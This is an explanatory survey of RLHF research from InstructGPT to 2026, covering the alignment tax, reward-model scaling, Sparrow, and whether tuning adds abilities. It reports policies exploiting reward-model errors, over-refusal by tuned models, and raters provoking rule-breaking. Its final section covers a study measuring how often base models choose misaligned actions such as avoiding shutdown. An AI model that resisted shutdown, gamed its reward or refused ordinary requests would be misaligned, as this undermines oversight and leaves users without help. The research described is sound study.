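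OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, but noted in a footnote to the announcement that the deployed versions used a "slightly different training method" from the models in the paper. According to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the API model text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. RLHF was used for its successor, text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, so anyone who judged RLHF by text-davinci-002 was seeing the effects of supervised training.

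Two days after that release, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) describes it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but from a newer base model and with added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

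## 2021 to 2022: assistants built on base models of different sizes and training

The evidence for InstructGPT's alignment tax came from one family of base models and one training recipe. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic trained assistants from its own base models, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without any demonstrations written by labellers. RLHF lowered the test scores of the models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of the two largest. Other assistants started from base models with different pretraining. OpenAI built its next models on a base model trained on billions of lines of source code, and DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter model.

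### A prompt in place of demonstrations

A model has to answer requests before people can compare its answers. OpenAI had used about 13,000 demonstrations to get GPT-3 to do this. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) instead placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's text. In each conversation, an AI assistant helps a person politely and accurately. None shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, presumably because they had learned during pretraining how such a character usually acts.

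A long prompt takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model. The researchers therefore trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there, which they called context distillation. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C),\; p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text after it, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. After reading it, the original model expects 64, and context distillation teaches the new model to expect 64 with nothing in front of it. Fine-tuning on the list would only teach the model that texts often count upwards from 1.

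Even a prompt affected small and large models differently. On two tests of Python programming, it made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. Askell and colleagues suspect that the long prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy at every size. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the text to be continued was itself toxic, it did so more for larger models.

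Contractors who chatted with the prompted models preferred larger ones up to 13 billion parameters, but rated the 52B model about the same as the 13B one. The researchers doubted that the two were equally capable and attributed the similar ratings to the brief instructions the contractors received and their incentive to finish quickly.

### Training on comparisons alone

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used context-distilled models as their starting policies. They ran the prompt through the 52B base model, recorded its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, and trained models of every size, down to 13M parameters, to match those probabilities.

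Crowdworkers then talked with the models and chose between two responses at each turn. In one dataset, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so that researchers could explore how badly the models might behave. The table shows the number of comparisons.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
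|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n from that model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 |

The labels were noisy. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's Reddit project. To make better use of the labels, the team first trained its reward models on public preference data, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. Askell and colleagues had found that this extra training let large reward models learn from far fewer human comparisons.

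On the helpfulness data, a reward model with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons had an accuracy of roughly

$$0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model's size adds 0.5. Model size also mattered less than the amount of data in WebGPT, but it mattered more in OpenAI's Reddit project.

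For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained the reward models and policies roughly once a week and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers, to collect comparisons between good responses, which the earlier data mostly lacked. To test whether this helped, they trained two 52B policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data, one using only the first batch of comparisons and the other using equal parts of all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is stronger evidence for fresh labels than the GPT-2 experiments provided, although the second policy also learned from the best-of-n data, and the crowdworkers had probably improved by the time they judged the later responses.

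Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on the dataset for one did worse than chance on the dataset for the other. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request because the crowdworkers had always picked the worse response. The team partly fixed this by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in later models, which refuse safe requests after too much safety training.

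Larger reward models were less affected by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the team gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13M reward model and by 1.5% for the 52B model.

### A tax on small models and a bonus for large ones

Bai and colleagues compared base models and RLHF policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of the small models but improved the 13B and 52B models on every test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. With worked examples, these two policies did about as well as their base models.

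A base model needs examples to work out what kind of answer a question calls for. The difference between the two conditions suggests that the bonus came from RLHF teaching the large models some of this in advance, so that examples added less. RLHF did not fully replace examples, though. On TruthfulQA, it closed a bit less than half of the gap between the base model's scores with and without them.

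Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Someone who had stopped at 2.7 billion parameters would have concluded that RLHF damages a model's abilities. They thought the difference was likely due to larger models forgetting less during fine-tuning, as earlier work had found.

The experiment favoured the large models because nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward models were between responses from 52B models. The small policies wrote quite different text, which the reward models had rarely seen, and their training was often unstable. Part of the small models' alignment tax may therefore come from poorly matched rewards. The question format also exaggerated the contrast between large and small models, since listing the answer options in the prompt helped large models and hurt small ones. Crowdworkers still preferred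 the small models after RLHF to the same models before it.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

As training went on, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. To see why, write the tuned policy as a small change to the starting policy $\rho$:

$$\pi(y) = \rho(y)\,\big(1 + \varepsilon\, h(y)\big).$$

Here $h$ describes which answers gain or lose probability, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. Because probabilities add up to 1, the average of $h$ under $\rho$ is zero. For small $\varepsilon$,

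$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[h^2], \qquad \text{gain in reward} = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[h\,r].$$

The divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy because it starts at its minimum, zero. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change because nobody had optimized the starting policy for it. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a good answer, with a reward of 1, or a bad answer, with a reward of 0. Raising the good answer's probability to 60% increases the average reward by 0.1 and produces a divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.082 nats.

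A divergence of 10 nats is a sizable change for a whole answer. But these answers had up to 128 tokens, and 10 nats spread over 128 tokens is less than 0.1 per token, so the argument may work token by token.

When policies of every size were trained and scored with the same 52B reward model, their reward curves were roughly parallel. A larger policy started with a higher reward and then gained about as much for a given KL divergence as a smaller one. If this held exactly, the size of the base model would affect only the starting reward. Bai and colleagues suggest that one could then predict a large model's result from its score before tuning and a training run on a small model. They also speculate that the straight part of the curve is where training concentrates on behaviour the model already has, and that the curve would bend away from a straight line if the model learned new skills.

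The KL penalty had little effect on these results. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 between two answers corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### A second reward model as a check

A rising reward is evidence of a better policy only if the reward model is accurate, so Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other only to score it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

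This check needs no new labels, but it can miss errors that both reward models share because they had the same pretraining and their labels came from the same crowdworkers. The researchers also trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly with a 52B reward model. Gao and colleagues later found the same advantage for larger reward models in experiments on overoptimization.

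The team also compared the reward model's predictions for the final models with crowdworkers' choices, and found that the policies had improved less than predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers judged the policies in conversations that the policies had helped to write.

### Base models trained on code

About 10% of the pretraining data for Anthropic's models was Python code. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the base models further on Python from GitHub and then applied the usual RLHF, which included almost no programming. They tested the models on HumanEval, which scores a model by running the Python functions it completes from descriptions. RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. For the 52B model, the improvement held even when it had up to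 100 attempts at each problem.

A prompt made up of a few short conversations, about two of them on code, improved the 52B code model slightly more than RLHF did. The programming skill therefore came from the code in the base model's training, and RLHF mainly made that skill easier to use. RLHF gave no advantage when the model was given buggy code, though a helpful model should still try to write correct code in that case.

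Gender bias also carried over from the base model. When Bai and colleagues measured which occupations the 52B model associated with men or women, the pattern after RLHF closely matched the pattern before it.

In 2022, OpenAI moved to a base model called code-davinci-002, which was trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code. OpenAI turned it into the supervised text-davinci-002, then the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, and finally the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) reconstruct this lineage in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, using an index of models that OpenAI published for researchers. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites the same index for the first three models.

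The improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, a popular comparison, overstates the effect of RLHF because the two models differ in both their base model and their tuning. Comparing text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 is fairer, and Ye and colleagues found that those two did about equally well on most of the nine kinds of language task they tested.

The researchers also found signs of an alignment tax. On one dataset, the models had to judge whether laptop reviewers liked particular features. With three worked examples, code-davinci-002 was right 97% of the time, text-davinci-002 85% and text-davinci-003 86%. Most of this loss appeared at the supervised stage, before any RLHF. These figures are rough because code-davinci-002 was tested on only 100 examples per dataset. On some other tasks, text-davinci-002 did better than its base model. OpenAI had not disclosed which tasks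 the fine-tuning data covered.

### Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started, as Anthropic had, with a prompt that showed the base model, Chinchilla, how an assistant behaves. They then fine-tuned Chinchilla on conversations that people had rated well and used the result as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant, Sparrow, could also search Google and show the user a quotation to support its answer.

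The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Raters either picked the best of several replies or tried to make the model break a specific rule. One reward model learned which replies people preferred, and another learned to recognize broken rules. Training on preferences alone led raters to prefer the policy's replies more often, but it also led the policy to break more rules, a conflict similar to the one at Anthropic. After training with both rewards, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations.

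Reinforcement learning changed only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. The other 64 kept their pretrained weights, mainly to save memory, since the policy, the reference model and the reward models could share them.

Chinchilla was a strong baseline for answering with evidence even when it was only prompted. When it chose to search, raters judged 70% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation. The figure was 57% after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% for the reinforcement learning policy when it chose between one reply with evidence and one without. The finished system, which picked the best of eight replies, reached 78%. As in WebGPT, some of the improvement came from having more replies to choose from. All these systems used the same base model, so the comparison doesn't show how its size affects the results.

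### Why InstructGPT paid a tax

Before OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning, InstructGPT at 175 billion parameters scored lower than its base model on several tests, while Anthropic's smaller model, at 52 billion, showed gains. This suggests that the alignment tax does not simply disappear in large models, though the two projects differed in many ways besides size.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistants |
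|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 175B | 52B |
| Starting policy | SFT on demonstrations | Context distillation of a prompt |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Customers' requests | 369,000 written by a language model and 137,000 from conversations with crowdworkers |
| Reward model | 6B | Up to 52B |
| Coefficient of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Pretraining text during RLHF | In the final version | None |
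| Tests that changed most clearly | Reading comprehension, translation, HellaSwag | Average of seven tests, including HellaSwag |

HellaSwag is the only test with clear results in both projects, and those results suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) explains part of the difference between them. Anthropic's large models, which had no comparable SFT stage, improved on HellaSwag. InstructGPT without pretraining text lost 3.8 points, and SFT alone accounted for 2.8 of them. With worked examples, SFT lowered the score by 5.0 points and PPO recovered 1.8 of them. On reading comprehension and translation, however, PPO lowered scores much more than SFT did, so the missing SFT stage cannot fully explain the difference between the projects.

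Later experiments confirm that SFT can cause a tax by itself. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe losses on tests of mathematics and general knowledge from ordinary SFT, and smaller losses from a version that limits each update, much as PPO does. InstructGPT's demonstrations also came from people, whereas Anthropic's policies learned from their own responses once RLHF began. *Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor* both link learning from a model's own responses to less forgetting. But a large KL divergence does not always mean a large tax, since its correlation with losses on other tasks was only 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing*.

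The choice of tests also matters. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined Anthropic's comparisons with tests like OpenAI's. They started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, after SFT and repeatedly fine-tuned it on its highest-scoring responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while accuracy on common-sense questions first rose and then fell. The same model could therefore get worse on the kind of test OpenAI emphasized and improve on the kind Anthropic used, especially if training stopped early. But the model was small, and most of the experiments did not use PPO.

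For the effect of size, the broadest evidence comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, who examined almost 30 combinations of models and training methods. They counted how many questions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because an average can hide both. Suppose a model scores 70% before and after tuning on questions with four options, but 10% of its answers change in each direction. Lucky guesses would explain about 3 of those 10 points:

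$$\frac{1 - 0.7}{4 - 1} \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.03.$$

The remaining 7 points are real losses, hidden by equally large gains.

Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, mostly of cultural and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less, as in Anthropic's experiments. The paper is inconsistent about whether the gains also shrink with size. The researchers gave the base models worked examples to teach them the answer format, so the gains did not come from format alone. They still think the gains mostly reflect easier access to what the model had already learned.

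None of these studies tuned models of 52 and 175 billion parameters in the same way, or isolated the effect of the reward model's size. On present evidence, larger models tend to have a smaller alignment tax. The SFT stage and the choice of tests probably account for much of the difference between OpenAI's results and Anthropic's.

Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce the tax without pretraining text, which outsiders often cannot get. Lin and colleagues averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

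$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight ends up halfway between its values in the two models. This gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other methods tested. On two of three groups of tests, it beat replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data, perhaps because the replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining collection. But Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably prevent forgetting across the wider range of training methods they studied. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* still used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons in its 2026 experiments on choosing training data.

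## 2022 to 2026: whether preference tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Researchers have argued about this idea ever since, often meaning different things by it. It can mean that tuning mainly changes a model's style, that it adds little ability, or that it leaves the values acquired in pretraining (tendencies in behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime) mostly in place. The evidence on style is strong, but the evidence on ability is mixed because tuning clearly raises some test scores. Experiments on values have mostly changed the pretraining text, and some of the effects lasted through later tuning.

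### What a small share of the compute can teach

OpenAI argued that the tuning had a limited ability to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the 175B model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT took 4.9 and PPO-ptx took 60, so the two tuning stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Ouyang and colleagues use these figures to make a different point, that tuning takes little compute and helped OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size would have.

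Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. InstructGPT's PPO-ptx run used a small share of the compute that went into pretraining its 175B base model, but that was still enough for two pretraining runs of a 1.3B model on 300 billion tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so each of those runs would take about 27 petaflop/s-days, and a model learns a great deal from just one. The PPO-ptx run used so much compute mainly because each token takes about 135 times as much compute to process with 175 billion parameters as with 1.3 billion.

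The amount of human input is a better guide. A ranking of nine answers, with no ties, is one of $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so it takes 18.5 bits to record. If labellers had ranked nine answers for every one of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's data, the rankings would fit in 77 kilobytes. Like the demonstrations, they would be far too little data to teach a network a new language.

Even so, a small number of labels does not prove that the model already had the ability. The simulated robot of 2017 got roughly one bit from each of its 900 comparisons, yet it started from a random policy and learned backflips by practising in the simulator. InstructGPT's policy had no simulator. Its other source of information was the reward model, a modified 6B version of GPT-3. The 1.3B policy could conceivably have learned something from this model that its own pretraining had not covered, but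 this is less plausible for the 175B policy. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore reasonable for its largest model, but testing it properly requires comparing models before and after tuning.

### Exams, a thousand examples and a prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base GPT-4 model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

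This is good evidence that RLHF did not add much factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence about other abilities, because a multiple-choice question only requires a model to pick from the listed answers. OpenAI kept the model's size, data and training method secret, so outsiders cannot work out how much tuning the model received while its scores stayed the same.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general claim, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange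 and wikiHow, the researchers wrote 200, and the other 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The topics varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples. It could hold a conversation without having seen one in fine-tuning, and adding 30 example conversations made it much better at this.

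LIMA shows that a good base model needs very few examples to start behaving like an assistant. Its comparison with text-davinci-003 does not show that 1,000 examples can replace RLHF, because the two systems had different base models. When OpenAI compared SFT and RLHF versions of GPT-3, its labellers preferred the RLHF version. LIMA's percentages also count ties in its favour, so its 43% against GPT-4 means that people preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases.

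Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning affects individual tokens. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave its base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. Most of the tokens it ranked lower related to style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer. When the tuned model named a dog breed and its weight, the base model ranked the same words first.

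If tuning mainly changes how an answer begins and how it is organized, a prompt should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers. It was similar to the prompt Anthropic had used in 2021, but much shorter. They called the method URIAL and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table shows the average scores.

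| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the prompt, the better base models matched their tuned versions, and the weakest fell slightly short. Tuning had also made some answers worse. The tuned Mistral model denied that Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model with the prompt answered correctly. The tuned 70B Llama refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. But Lin and colleagues found the prompted models weak at coding and mathematics, and did not recommend replacing tuning with a prompt for those tasks.

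The count of changed tokens also has weaknesses. It gives every token equal weight, and the base model always continues text that the tuned model has already written. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a base model with only its output layer adjusted adds $204, $160 and $330 and gets $894. The fully tuned model gets the correct answer, $694, which differs by only one digit.

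### When raters mistake style for ability

Much of the evidence from LIMA and URIAL consists of ratings, and raters can reward an answer for sounding competent. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) report in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this misled them at first. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of material that included ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

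The models had learned to write like ChatGPT without becoming more capable. Their scores on tests of knowledge, coding and factual questions stayed flat or fell as the researchers added imitation data. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. A larger base model improved the scores far more than additional data did.

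This supports the view that ability comes from the base model. However, when Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one test, its accuracy on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. The training set was too small to contain many of the test's answers, so the model probably learned to retrieve facts it had already seen and state them in the expected form.

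Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared the two kinds of data by fine-tuning the same base model, Llama-3 8B, once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The first version answered 14.7% of questions correctly on the GSM8K mathematics test, and the second answered 46.5% correctly. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the first version 84.4% of the time and the second 0.24%. An evaluation like LIMA's could therefore favor a model that is much worse at mathematics.

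They also sorted the mistakes into types. About 100 examples were enough to remove most of the formatting errors, in line with the hypothesis. Errors in reasoning kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Across four tasks, accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so such a curve has to flatten eventually, but it had not done so by 1,000 examples. Larger models gained more from additional examples than smaller ones did.

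These gains are hard to explain as style alone, but they could still come from using existing skills more reliably. Another experiment in the paper shows why that is difficult to rule out. The researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, while a version fine-tuned to reason in several steps answered 32%, although its fine-tuning data contained no news from that period. But Raghavendra and colleagues also found that such a model was better at learning and using new facts once they were supplied, so they consider the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

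More recent work still distinguishes form from reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what chat tuning changes is style but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a minimal round of SFT teaches a 1-billion-parameter base model the form of a solution, and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. Neither paper settles whether the base model could already have found the solutions given enough attempts, which researchers test by sampling from it many times.

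### Measuring the change in bits

Part of this dispute comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measurable version. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \ge \delta\}.$$

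Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P$ a program that uses them. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

The program can be a prompt, a set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a set of changes to the weights. The researchers count the bits in a text by compressing it with the model itself. A token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2 and ten bits if the probability is 1/1,024, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so each result is an upper limit on its length.

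Some of the programs are very short. Without a program, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32B Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7B model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. With random weights, the 7B model never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, so the ability did not come from the programs alone.

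This partly reconciles LIMA with its critics. A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's performance on a task, while the last few points may take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to the work on output layers, finding that training only the output layer produced neither short programs nor high scores. An ability that this training fails to bring out may therefore still be present in the base model.

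Their results also show what full post-training adds. The best GSM8K score they could reach with the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and performance levelled off only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had raised the best score and made the ability much easier to reach. The researchers interpret this as bringing out what the model had learned in pretraining, but the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the gain.

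The measure also ignores how long a program runs, so a short program could have a model practise for months and learn something new. To guard against this, the definition requires that the task need a long program when no model is available, but the researchers could not measure that length. A short program is therefore good evidence that a base model is close to having an ability, but not proof that it already has it.

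### Lost variety and misplaced confidence

Preference-tuned models often do not keep the base model's range of answers or its estimates of how likely each answer is to be right, though they should if tuning only brought out existing abilities. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models, meaning that they concentrate probability on fewer outputs. For example, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits when the probabilities of two outputs shift from 50/50 to 90/10.

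InstructGPT showed a version of this on tests of social bias, which measure how evenly a model splits its probability between two similar sentences. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT split it less evenly than it did without that instruction. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern of stereotypes in the change. The tuned models seemed more certain of their choices, whether or not the sentences were stereotypical. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examines a related loss, in which prompts become less effective at steering a model towards different perspectives.

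Tuning can also affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy shows how this can break down without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and is right to do so. If the reward model scores A higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds become

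$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times e^{1/0.5} \approx 17.$$

The tuned model now gives A a probability of about 95%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Its score on a multiple-choice exam would stay the same, because it still ranks A first. RLHF can therefore make a model overconfident without lowering its exam scores.

The measured effect of RLHF on calibration depends on the starting model. *SuperHF* (2023) cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF significantly harmed calibration, but its own results were mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, RLHF reduced the calibration error of a LLaMA base model from 0.0212 to 0.0162. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, RLHF made calibration worse, leaving an error of 0.0102. A supervised method that also used human feedback reduced the same model's error to 0.0050. Worse calibration is thus a common side effect of RLHF but not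 an unavoidable result of learning from preferences.

### Changing the pretraining text

A model's values can be tested by seeing how it responds to harmful requests or difficult choices. LIMA was tuned on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which were full or partial refusals, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 malicious ones. It did worse when a harmful purpose was only implied. A few examples can therefore bring out cautious behaviour, but not reliably. Researchers can also study the base model's influence by changing its pretraining data and keeping the later tuning the same.

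*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) was an early attempt to use preference scores for text during pretraining itself, so that the model learned to associate text with its score. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025), this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models of around 100 million parameters.

Maini and colleagues scored web text for safety and had a language model rewrite the moderately unsafe parts with explanations and context. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational texts about why such requests are harmful. Before any tuning, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this data complied with 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for a model of the same size trained on ordinary web text.

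After safety tuning, the two kinds of model looked almost equally safe, and both complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference came back when the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of math problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the GSM8K fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds to the data in the row above.

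| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Educational texts added | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text from the pretraining data made the model less safe, perhaps because it had then seen few examples of harmful requests before it was trained to refuse them. The best version was also pretrained with a special marker inserted throughout unsafe passages. When generating text, it could avoid continuations likely to lead to the marker, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. Compliance was about 30% when the marker was introduced only during fine-tuning.

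Maini and colleagues conclude that tuning suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it. Their experiment supports this for small models, but they used far more safety data in pretraining than in tuning, so it doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The rewritten texts also came from Llama 3.1, and at least the educational ones came from its instruction-tuned version, so some effects of that earlier tuning probably reached the new model through its pretraining data. The researchers are inconsistent about whether the model became less helpful, mentioning a modest increase in needless refusals in the introduction but reporting none in the results.

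In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training text includes so much about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems made either good or bad choices in high-stakes situations.

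Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Some questions came from articles and resembled situations in the invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
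|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
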